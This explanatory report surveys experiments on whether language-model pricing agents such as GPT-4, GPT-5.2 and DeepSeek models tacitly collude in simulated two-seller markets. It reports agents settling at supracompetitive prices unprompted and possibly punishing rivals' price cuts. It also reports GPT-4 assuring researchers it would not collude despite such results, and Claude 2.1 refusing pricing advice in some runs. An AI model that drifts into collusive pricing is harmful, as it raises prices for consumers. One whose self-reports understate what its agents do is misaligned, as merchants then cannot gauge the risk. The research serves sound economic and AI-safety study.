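# Testing language-model pricing and trading agents for tacit collusion

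## What is tacit collusion, and why test language models for it?

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high by the way they react to each other, without any agreement or communication. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner has noticed that the other matches any price cut within hours. A cut then wins no customers for long, so neither owner makes one, and drivers pay more than they would if the stations competed on price. In explicit collusion, competitors agree, in messages or speech, to fix prices or divide a market. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) gives the example of two merchants who meet in a tavern to plan a joint price rise. US law has banned such deals for well over a century. Most legal scholars hold that antitrust law does not cover tacit collusion because it lacks an "agreement", a premise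 that Sethi (2026) disputes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* for cases where algorithms set the prices.

Many sellers now let software set their prices, and some have begun to use large language models, the programs behind services like ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text and respond to written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing. The worry is that such systems might arrive at tacit collusion without anyone at the firms intending it. It is usually hard to tell from real market data whether this has happened, because a high price can have many causes and firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Researchers therefore build small artificial markets, let software agents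 set the prices, and compare the results with two benchmark prices that they can calculate exactly.

### A market with two sellers

The usual test market comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. A few sellers offer similar products. In each period every seller picks a price without seeing what the others are about to pick, and then the customers choose. Because the products differ a little, a seller who charges slightly more than a rival loses some customers and keeps the rest. A logit demand function describes how the customers divide:

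$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the number of units that seller $i$ sells at price $p_i$, $a_i$ is the quality of its product, and $a_0$ stands for the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes: when it is close to zero, a tiny price difference sends almost everyone to the cheaper seller. One can think of 100 customers who each buy one unit from somebody or go home. (Calvano and colleagues had no factor of 100. Fish and colleagues added it because "80.4 units sold" seemed a more natural thing to show a language model than "0.804 units sold".) With a cost of $c_i$ per unit, the seller's profit for the period is

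$$\pi_i = (p_i - c_i)\,q_i$$

In the standard version there are two sellers, each with cost 1 and quality 2, buying nothing has appeal 0, and $\mu$ is 0.25.

A seller's best response is the price that maximises its current profit, given what its rivals charge. Take a seller who serves a fraction $s$ of the customers and considers a small price rise. The rise earns a little more on every sale. It also drives customers away, at a rate of $s(1-s)/\mu$, and each of them was worth $p - c$. The gain and the loss cancel exactly when

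$$p - c = \frac{\mu}{1-s}$$

If both sellers satisfy this condition, neither gains by changing only its own price. The price at which this happens is called the Nash price, and it is the competitive benchmark. In the standard market it is about 1.47, and each seller serves 47 of the 100 customers. Any higher price is called supracompetitive.

An owner who controlled both products would calculate differently, because they would lose no profit when a customer switched from one product to the other. They would lose profit only when a customer stopped buying altogether, so the condition becomes $p - c = \mu/(1-2s)$. Solving it gives the monopoly price, about 1.92, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

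The monopoly price is hard for two separate sellers to keep because each can earn more by undercutting it. If one seller charges 1.92, the other maximizes its profit by charging about 1.66.

| Situation | Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 1.47 and 1.47 | 47.1 and 47.1 | 22.3 and 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 and 1.92 | 36.5 and 36.5 | 33.75 and 33.75 |
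| One seller cuts, the other stays | 1.66 and 1.92 | 62.2 and 21.7 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

The seller who cuts its price earns 41.2 instead of 33.75, and the one who keeps the high price earns less than even the competitive profit. When prices are high, customers pay more and fewer of them buy. About six in 100 buy nothing at the Nash price, compared with 27 in 100 at the monopoly price.

Simulated sellers rarely land exactly on either benchmark, so researchers place them on a scale where 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. There is one scale for prices and another for profits:

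$$\text{price index} = \frac{p - p^N}{p^M - p^N} \qquad\qquad \text{profit index} = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

The superscripts $N$ and $M$ mark the Nash and monopoly values. The two indices can differ substantially for the same market. If both sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.50, but each seller earns 30.4 and the profit index is 0.71, because most of the extra profit comes from the first part of the price rise. If both charge 2.20, which is above the monopoly price, the price index is 1.6 and the profit index falls to 0.53. A figure such as "70 percent of the way to monopoly" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which index it refers to.

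### When a price cut does not pay

If the market opened for only one day, both sellers would cut their prices, and the price would end up at 1.47. Real sellers compete repeatedly, so a price cut today can reduce their future profits. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a seller values those future profits. A seller with $\delta = 0.95$ treats 100 earned next period as worth 95 now.

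Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and each follows a simple rule: if the other ever cuts, charge the Nash price for good. Economists call this a grim trigger. A seller who goes along earns $\pi^M$ in every period, which is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in total. A seller who cuts earns the one-period profit from cutting, $\pi^D$, and the Nash profit ever after, worth $\pi^D + \delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. Going along is at least as good when

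$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N} = \frac{41.17 - 33.75}{41.17 - 22.29} \approx 0.39$$

Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold for this market at about 40 percent. At the value they use, $\delta = 0.95$, staying at the monopoly price is worth 675, while cutting it is worth only about 465.

A punishment is a rival's reply to a price cut that makes the cut unprofitable, and it can be milder than the grim trigger. If the rival charges the Nash price for one period and both sellers then return to 1.92, the seller that cut its price gains 7.4 immediately and loses 11.5 one period later. The cut is therefore unprofitable if $\delta$ is above roughly 0.65, so sellers this patient can deter each other with a mild, brief punishment.

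This works only if each seller can see what its rival charged in the past, so that it can react to a cut, and cares about future profit, so that the rival's reaction deters it from cutting its own price. Even then, high prices can last but are not guaranteed. Charging 1.47 in every period is just as stable, since neither seller gains by moving away from it alone, and so are many prices in between. The sellers have to settle on one of these prices without talking, and people seem to be bad at this. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was frequent with two human sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more, though they add that groups of three or four did better in some later experiments. For a long time, this difficulty was a reason not to worry much about tacit collusion.

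### Simple algorithms that learned to punish

The 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues weakened that reason. They put the pricing in the hands of Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest methods by which a program can learn from trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the pair of prices charged in the previous period, and each column for a price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Every cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, and after each period the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

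$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and new information, which is the profit $\pi$ just earned plus the discounted value of the best option in the new situation $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the new information. At first the program always picks a price at random. It does so less and less often over time, and most of the time it charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row. It has no information about demand, no way to message its rival and no instruction to keep prices up.

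Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, letting two such programs play until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods in a row. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. Prices almost always ended above the Nash price and seldom reached the monopoly price.

The high prices could still have come from a failure to learn. Waltman and Kaymak had reported in 2008 that Q-learning programs choosing quantities instead of prices held back output, and that the effect was even larger for programs with no memory, which could not have punished a rival. So Calvano and colleagues removed, one at a time, two things that collusion needs, memory and enough weight on future profit. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. When the discount factor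 $\delta$ fell to 0.35, below the threshold worked out above, the profit index fell to 0.16, of which up to 0.12 could come from the coarse price grid. The index rose slightly again at still lower discount factors, which they attributed to a side effect of $\delta$ on the speed of learning. They also checked whether each program could have earned more against its rival's final strategy. In the setting they studied most closely, neither program could have done so in about half the sessions, and the average shortfall was 0.2 percent of profit.

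Their most influential check was a forced deviation test, in which the experimenter copies a running market, makes one agent cut its price, and compares the rival's reply with what happens in the unaltered market. Here one program was forced to cut to its best response for a single period and then returned to its own strategy. The rival cut its price in the next period. Where both programs had settled at 1.78, for instance, the rival cut by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and cost the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits. After small forced cuts, *both* programs went even lower in the following period, which fits punishment much better than a gradual return to the earlier prices.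 The grim trigger never appeared, as one would expect of programs that keep trying random prices, since under it one random cut would have trapped both at low prices.

The pattern weakened but persisted in more complicated markets. The profit index was 0.85 with two sellers in that setting, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. A third party that entered and left the market at random weakened the pattern most, pushing the index below 0.60 and making price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

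Researchers still dispute how far these results are specific to Q-learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists several later studies in which seemingly collusive prices arose from too little exploration or from the form of the learning rule, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that one group found no collusion once the programs explored enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work in which programs that learned only from the prices they actually charged stayed near the monopoly price, while programs that also worked out what every other price would have earned them priced competitively. The same paper proves that some starting values in the table guarantee high prices. These findings do not explain away the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed, but they do mean that "algorithms collude" is too broad a reading of their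 paper.

The more practical objection was that the programs took longer to settle than any firm would wait. They needed 850,000 periods on average at the middle of the parameter grid, and several million at some settings. The authors noted that this would take several years or more if each period lasted a few minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites a field study by Assad and co-authors in which prices changed about once an hour. At that pace, 850,000 periods would last 97 years.

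Calvano and colleagues had partial answers. Profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and a firm could do much of the training in a simulation before using the program in a real market. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular opponent. The index then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Faster methods exist, and *Convergence to collusion* describes a class of them that learned to collude much sooner in some runs. Still, *Online Optimization Algorithms* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing, and Fish and colleagues add that competitors could easily exploit programs that use it. The 2020 study was a strong proof of concept, but its value as a forecast about shops and airlines was open to doubt.

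Papers define collusion differently. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using the word only for high prices that rest on rewards and punishments. Harrington later proposed a looser definition with Abada, Lambin and Meylahn, in which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes "without human design to produce those outcomes". The four offered this definition as provisional because they thought it premature to be more precise. Fish and colleagues adopt it, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses a similar one. The looser definition doesn't require punishment, so a market can meet it and still fail a forced deviation test.

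### What changes with a language model

A language model receives text and returns text, and it keeps no memory between requests. To set prices, it needs a small program that calls it repeatedly and acts on its answers. The model and the program together are called a language-model agent. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, the program sends each seller's model a new text in every period. The text contains a goal in ordinary English (maximise the user's profit in the long run), the cost per unit, a hint about the highest sensible price, and a record of the last 100 periods with everyone's prices and the seller's own sales and profits. It also contains the notes that the model wrote to itself in the previous period. The model returns an explanation of its thinking (its written reasoning, or chain of thought), new notes and a price. Nobody tells the model the demand function or that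 its competitor is a machine.

The objection about training time doesn't apply to such an agent, because its training is over before the market opens. The developer has already trained the model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and then to give answers that people find helpful, so it can follow instructions in many settings, including pricing. A seller who wanted such an agent would need a subscription and a paragraph of instructions. A run in this experiment lasts 300 periods, which was enough for agents built on GPT-4 to reach supracompetitive prices around the start of 2024. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the result holds with the much newer GPT-5.2.

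Language models are harder to inspect than Q-learning programs. With Q-learning, the experimenter can read from a table what the program would do after any pair of prices. A language model has no such table, and Fish and colleagues call it an open question what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars. Researchers have to learn about the agent mostly from its behavior, as they would with a human subject. Unlike in a human experiment, though, they can return a simulated market to any earlier period, change one thing and run it again.

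Tests for tacit collusion can measure capability, which is what an agent can do when asked, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when not asked. A researcher could test capability by telling two agents to keep prices as high as they can without exchanging messages, and seeing how far they get. Testing propensity involves giving them an ordinary commercial goal, saying nothing about cooperation, and seeing where prices settle. Fish and colleagues tested propensity. They first checked a more basic skill by giving each candidate model a market to itself, and chose the one that did best at finding the profitable price. They regard this as a minimum requirement. If an agent cannot find a good price when it is alone, its prices against a rival might be high or low because of incompetence, so we can learn little from them about competition.

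That problem also makes a good result less reassuring. A model that prices competitively only because it is too weak to sustain collusion may start colluding when its developer releases a better version. The result is more reassuring if the model could collude but does not. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing both whether the model can collude and whether it does.

Propensity is the harder of the two to define, because it is unclear what counts as "when not asked". An instruction to maximise long-run profit does not mention collusion, but a patient seller with an equally patient rival can follow it by setting high prices backed by punishment. The competitive price is also stable, as the arithmetic above showed, so the instruction by itself does not determine which price the agents will reach. That also depends on the model's training and the exact wording of the request. Fish and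 colleagues compared two prompts with the same stated goal and found clearly higher prices under one of them, although neither included an instruction to set high prices.

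## Do language-model sellers raise prices without being told to?

In a market that Fish and colleagues at Harvard and Penn State built, pairs of GPT-4 agents raised prices without being told to, and so did pairs of GPT-5.2 agents two years later. A few phrases in the instructions strongly affected how far above the Nash price the agents settled. The researchers also tried to explain why the agents priced this way, but their evidence for that is weaker.

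### One period of the market

To choose a model for the experiment, the authors had five candidates from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set prices in a market without competitors, with three runs of 300 periods for each model. Only GPT-4 reached the most profitable price, and it did so in all three runs, earning 99 percent of the maximum profit in nearly every period after the first 100. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended by the sixth period because the model refused to give pricing advice that could "take advantage of consumers".

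In the market with two sellers, the program begins each period by putting together a text for each of them. The paper includes an example from period 10 of a run, with an opening instruction slightly different from those in the main experiment. After the instruction come two facts about the product: a unit costs $1 to produce, and no customer would pay more than $4.51. The second figure is 2.34 times the monopoly price, and its purpose is to keep the model from trying absurdly high prices. Next come two files that the model filled in one period earlier. PLANS.txt, for prices to try next, contains a plan to stay slightly below the competitor for a few rounds. INSIGHTS.txt, for lessons so far, contains the conclusion that the best price is about $0.25 to $0.50 below the competitor's. Then comes the market record. These are five of its nine entries in the example:

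| Period | Own price | Competitor's price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |

The record leaves out the competitor's sales and profit. The program sends a separate request to the other seller's model, with the same market history from that seller's side. Once both models have replied, the program puts their prices into the demand formula, calculates what each seller sold and earned, adds the results to the two records and starts the next period.

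In a market without competitors, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when both files stayed in place, but in only six of 12 when they were emptied after every period.

In this example, the two sellers reached a high price from above. One opened at 1.50, close to the Nash price of 1.47, and the other at 3.75. They met at 1.85 in period 8, and then each cut its price by five cents, so neither gained an advantage. At 1.80, each earned 32.66, nearly the monopoly profit of 33.75. A seller could still have earned more by undercutting, about 36.4 if it cut to 1.61 while the other stayed at 1.80.

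The text never gives the number of periods. Knowing it would undermine tacit collusion, at least between perfectly rational sellers. Neither seller could punish a price cut made in the last period, so both would cut then. Since they would cut in the last period regardless, neither would have a reason to keep prices high in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

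### The same goal in two wordings

The opening instruction has two versions, P1 and P2. Both give the model the same top priority, to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", and both encourage it to explore many pricing strategies. P1 then repeats the goal and adds that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead allows "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also instructs the model to commit to a strategy only once it is confident that no other would earn more. Neither version mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

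Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each version, giving both sellers the same version in every run. A language model might treat a price of $18 differently from one of $1.80, so they multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 in a third of the runs and by 10 in another third, then divided the results by the same factor. They judged each run by its last 50 periods.

Prices and profits were above the Nash level under both versions. With P2, the average price was 1.69 and each seller earned 28.6 per period, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly profits. With P1, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the sellers' joint profit was close to the monopoly level. With 21 runs, the difference in prices is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), but the evidence for a difference in profits is weaker (p < 0.05).

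The P2 result is better evidence than the P1 result on whether agents raise prices on their own. P1 arguably discourages price cuts, since agents may well see a cut as an action that undermines profitability. P2 practically recommends undercutting, yet the sellers still kept their prices well above the Nash price.

P2's sentence saying that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more product sold gave GPT-4 no new information. When the authors asked fresh agents whether this was true, before they had seen any market data, P1 and P2 agents each answered yes 20 times out of 20. Any effect the sentence had on prices must therefore have come about in some other way, for instance by making undercutting a more prominent option. The comparison cannot isolate that effect, however, because P2 also differs from P1 in its invitation to take risks and its warning against settling too early.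 An agent that experiments more is more likely to find out that a lower price is more profitable.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and again found higher prices under the P1 wording than under P2, although the average price under P2 was below the Nash price.

### Noise, unequal sellers and impatience

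A result from one simple, symmetrical market might not hold in others, so the paper varies the set-up in several ways, one at a time.

They first made demand noisy. The appeal of buying nothing varied at random among −0.05, 0 and 0.05, instead of staying at 0 as in the standard market. They also added a sentence to the instructions saying that the same price might earn different profits on different days. In 21 runs with each version, the sellers again charged more than the Nash price, and P1 again led to higher prices than P2. This was a mild test, because noise that small changes the benchmark prices by no more than 0.1 percent and each seller could still see exactly what its rival had charged. Noise is a more serious threat to tacit collusion when rivals' prices are hidden, because a seller whose sales fall cannot tell whether a rival secretly cut its price or demand happened to be low.

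In the next experiment, one seller had a better product, with a quality of 2.75 instead of 2. Both sellers still charged more than their own Nash prices, although coordination could have been harder because no single price suits both. The seller with the better product charged more and earned more. The difference between P1 and P2 was only marginally significant here, with 12 runs for each.

The authors also set up a mixed market, meaning one whose sellers run different models, instructions or algorithms. One seller had P1 and the other had P2. Both sellers' prices stayed above Nash. The P1 seller charged more than the P2 seller and earned less, and it also charged less than P1 sellers do when they face each other. This may give merchants a reason to prefer something like P2, even though P1 keeps prices higher. But whether a merchant would gain by switching from P1 to P2 depends on how the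 P2 seller's profit compares with what two P1 sellers earn. That comparison is less clear, because two P1 sellers earn close to the monopoly profit.

The last change came from Joseph Harrington, the economist whose definitions of collusion appeared above. Telling a model to care less about future profit should lower prices, because it weakens the threat of punishment. Economists have observed this effect in laboratory experiments with people. In spring 2025, the authors replaced the long-run goal in P2 with an instruction to maximise profits over many periods while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later".

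The change to P2 made almost no difference to prices or profits. Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original P2, and the average profit was 28.3, compared with 28.6. Unexpectedly, the agents' written plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, leads the model to write more about the future, much as people told not to think of something end up thinking of it.

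A simpler reason the instruction might have failed is that it contains no discount rate. Even a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers to be paid sooner, and high prices can be stable in this market down to a factor of about 0.39. So the experiment shows that a vague appeal to impatience does not lower prices, but it did not test how agents would respond to an explicit and very steep discount rate.

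### Looking for the cause in the agents' notes

Sellers who keep prices high because they expect punishment should worry about price wars. The researchers looked for this worry in the GPT-4 agents' written plans. They split all the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences, 49 percent of which came from P1 runs. Of the 239 sentences that contained "price war" or "pricing war", 60 percent came from P1 runs.

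An agent could also mention a price war because it means to start one. To check for this, the authors used an embedding model, a program that turns a sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They built one reference list from sentences like "Avoid a price war" and another from sentences like "Start a price war", then compared each of the 239 sentences with both. All but 18 were closer to the "avoid" list. The method also sorted 14 test sentences correctly, although eight of those had been used to build the reference lists.

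These numbers show only that P1 agents charge more and write somewhat more about avoiding price wars. The text might not influence the price, since research has repeatedly found that a language model's written reasoning need not reflect what determines its answer. The authors therefore devised an experiment they call implantation.

The researchers went back to an early point in a finished run, just before one of the periods from 2 to 13. They kept the record of past prices but replaced one seller's plans with a single sentence, such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and emptied its insights file. Then they had the model set that period's price again and compared it with the original. Three such sentences, 42 runs, two sellers and 12 periods gave 3,024 comparisons.

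The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average. The authors estimate this as about 5 percent of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus cost). By the benchmarks for this market, it is closer to 4 percent of that markup, or about 9 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. The effect was larger in P2 runs (0.058) than in P1 runs (0.020). The authors take this as a sign that P1 agents already tended to avoid price wars, so another reminder had less effect.

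They repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommend undercutting, including "Continue with aggressive undercutting when the competitor's price drops". These sentences lowered the price by 0.038 on average, and this time the effect was larger in P1 runs (0.050) than in P2 runs (0.025).

The second experiment also helps with a weakness of the first. In the first, the authors emptied the insights file as well as replacing the plans, and the empty file might have affected the price by itself. They emptied it in the second experiment too, but prices moved in the opposite direction, so the gap of 0.077 between the two results must come mostly from the content of the implanted sentences. This is good evidence that GPT-4's notes influenced its prices.

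It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains the high prices at the end of the runs. The implants tested the early periods, before prices had settled, and measured a single price each time. Fewer than one in 100 of the 25,200 sets of plans from the 42 runs mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they found few such sentences, and claim only that concern about price wars explains part of the behaviour.

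The researchers also used a program to sort all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Sentences about undercutting the competitor were the most typical of P2, and sentences about keeping the price within a range that had been profitable were the most typical of P1, which is consistent with the prices the agents set. Another group is largely about reducing production costs, which no seller in this market can do, so at least some of what the agents wrote was generic business advice.

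### How closely one price follows the other

If sellers punish price cuts, a low price from one should lead to a low price from the other soon afterwards. The authors looked for this pattern in the prices from period 101 onwards, using a linear regression:

$$p_t = k + b_1\,p_{t-1} + b_2\,r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $p_t$ is a seller's price in period $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is its own previous price, $r_{t-1}$ is its rival's previous price, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error term. The constant $k$ differs for each seller in each run, so that generally high prices in one run do not look like sellers reacting to each other. The coefficient $b_2$ measures how strongly a seller follows its rival's price, and $b_1$ measures how long a change in its own price lasts.

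| Instruction | Own previous price ($b_1$) | Rival's previous price ($b_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 |

With P1, when a rival charged 10 cents less in one period, the seller charged about one cent less in the next, other things being equal. About half of that change carried over to the following period, a quarter to the one after, and so on. With P2, the reaction was about a fifth of a cent and only marginally significant. Fish and colleagues conclude that the agents' behavior is consistent with rewards and punishments, and that the pattern is stronger under P1, the instruction that leads to higher prices.

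This evidence is consistent with punishment but does not establish it. A one-cent cut in response to a ten-cent cut would hardly deter anyone, and in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) obtained a larger coefficient, 0.21, from an agent that had no reason to punish because its goal covered only the current period. The link between reaction and price level also did not reappear in DeepSeek-V3.1, where Garra measured 0.077 under P1 and 0.165 under P2.

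### The same experiment with GPT-5.2

GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and a newer one might have been capable enough to work out that undercutting pays, or to collude better. In February 2026, the authors ran the P1 market another 21 times with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They set it to "high" reasoning effort, so it reasoned for longer before answering.

The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, and each seller earned 27.19 per period on average. On the scales from 0 (Nash) to 1 (monopoly), this gives

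$$\text{price index} = \frac{1.79 - 1.47}{1.92 - 1.47} \approx 0.71 \qquad \text{profit index} = \frac{27.19 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.43$$

The sellers appear to have gone most of the way to monopoly by the price index, but less than half of the way by the profit index. Part of the difference arises because both indexes are averages over 21 quite different runs. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89. They actually earned much less, so their prices must have varied a good deal between runs, between periods, or between the two sellers. The average price rises and the average profit falls when prices in a run are far above 1.92, or when one seller charges far too much and loses its customers to the other.

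The medians support this explanation. The median price was 1.72 and the median profit 29.19, which correspond to indices of 0.56 and 0.60. A typical run was therefore a little more than halfway to monopoly by either measure, and a few runs with very high prices probably pulled the two averages apart. The GPT-4 runs for which the paper gives exact averages show a much smaller gap:

| Agents | Average price | Price index | Average profit | Profit index |
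|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with P2 | 1.689 | 0.49 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with P2, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.685 | 0.48 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 27.19 | 0.43 |

Under P1, GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 had under P2 but earned less. Its profits were also well below the near-monopoly profits GPT-4 had earned under P1. The tendency towards high prices therefore persisted after two years of progress in language models, but the newer model was no better at turning high prices into profit. The replication did not include P2 runs with GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from it whether wording affects the newer model as strongly.

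Tran and Yu independently ran the same design with GPT-5.2 and found that outcomes varied widely between sessions, with only some pairs of agents settling at a high price. They used the P1 instruction in eight sessions of 100 periods. Two sessions reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, and one ended with the two sellers' prices far apart. Two more settled at low prices, and in the last two, prices were still falling when the session ended. The average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, which was not a significant difference. The longer runs of Fish and colleagues averaged 1.22 times, but with only eight sessions, Tran and Yu could easily have missed an effect of that size.

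### What the authors concede

Fish and colleagues describe their market as simple and note that they studied only one length of run. Costs never change, no new competitor arrives, and customers do not remember what they paid last time. Some of these simplifications may not matter much. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents of this design also keep prices high when the cheapest seller takes the whole market, and Fish and colleagues found low bids under one of two instructions in a small auction experiment. Other simplifications could make their result understate how much sellers raise prices. Their sellers could communicate only through prices, while agents in real businesses may have other ways to communicate.

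The study never forced an agent to cut its price to see how its rival would respond. Its evidence on punishment comes from the agents' notes and the regression, so the evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 agents reach supracompetitive prices is much stronger than the evidence that they enforce those prices by punishing rivals.

It is unclear why the models avoid price wars. One possibility the authors raise is that the models may learn to do so from publicly available writing about antitrust, including court cases and papers like their own. This is hard to check because researchers cannot yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular documents. If it is true, every new case against algorithmic pricing would add to the material that the next model learns from.

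A merchant who wants to avoid this may not learn of the risk by asking the model. In October 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. It answered that it would not, and that setting prices together with competitors is illegal in many places. This accurately described explicit collusion, but it did not indicate what prices GPT-4 agents had set in the experiment, where they had no one to make an agreement with.

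## Does it still happen with more sellers and different models?

Almost every market described so far had two sellers running the same model. Real sellers often face several competitors, who may buy their software from different companies. Two studies tested whether high prices survive such differences. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two similar agents charged 22 percent more than the Nash price. The markup was only 10 percent when one agent was impatient, 7 percent when one had less data, and 3 percent in a market with five sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee of Pusan National University put models from four companies into the same markets and found that mixing them did not in itself make the markets less collusive. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured collusion differently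 and varied different things.

### Impatient sellers and sellers with less data

Keppo and colleagues start from the grim trigger. Its threat has to deter both sellers, so one impatient seller can make high prices unsustainable however patient the other is. They then suppose that a rival notices a cut only with probability $m$. Seller $i$ keeps to the high price if

$$\delta_i \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^C + m\,(\pi^C - \pi^N)}$$

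where $\pi^C$ is the profit when both charge the high price, and $\pi^D$ and $\pi^N$ are again the profits from cutting and from the Nash price. For the monopoly price in the standard market, the threshold rises from the familiar 0.39 to 0.56 if the rival notices half of all cuts, and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. When one seller has less data, it is therefore the better-informed seller that is more tempted to cut, since its rival may not notice.

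The test of these predictions used the standard logit market and agents built on an open 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The instructions stated each agent's discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for one that should care only about current profit. Each pairing had ten runs. A run ended when the prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

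| Sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | +22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | +10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | +7% |
| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | +21% |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 (lower price) | +2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 (lower price) | +8% |

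An explicit discount factor of zero brought prices down to the Nash level, whereas the vaguer appeal to impatience that Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 had almost no effect. The mixed pair charged 1.62, close to the midpoint of 1.64 between the patient pair's price and the impatient pair's. Replacing one patient seller with an impatient one therefore moved the market about halfway to competition, which does not show that the difference between sellers itself lowers prices.

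Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 and two impatient ones charged 1.05, barely above cost. A mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the midpoint of those prices, 1.68. They count this as the same pattern because the mixed pair charged less than the patient pair. However, the patient pair's price was far above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 23.9, hardly more than the competitive profit of 22.3. If both charge 2.00, each earns 33.3, which is nearly the monopoly profit. So replacing one patient agent with an impatient one may have brought the market closer to the outcome a cartel would want.

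The result on data is also hard to interpret because the study has no market in which neither seller sees the other's prices, so the drop to 1.58 could come from missing data rather than from unequal access to it. In the one run described in detail, the uninformed agent chose 1.60 at the start and stayed there. The informed one tried 1.65, got no response, tested lower prices and settled at 1.55. The formula describes sellers at a high price that either could undercut unnoticed, but these two never reached such a price.

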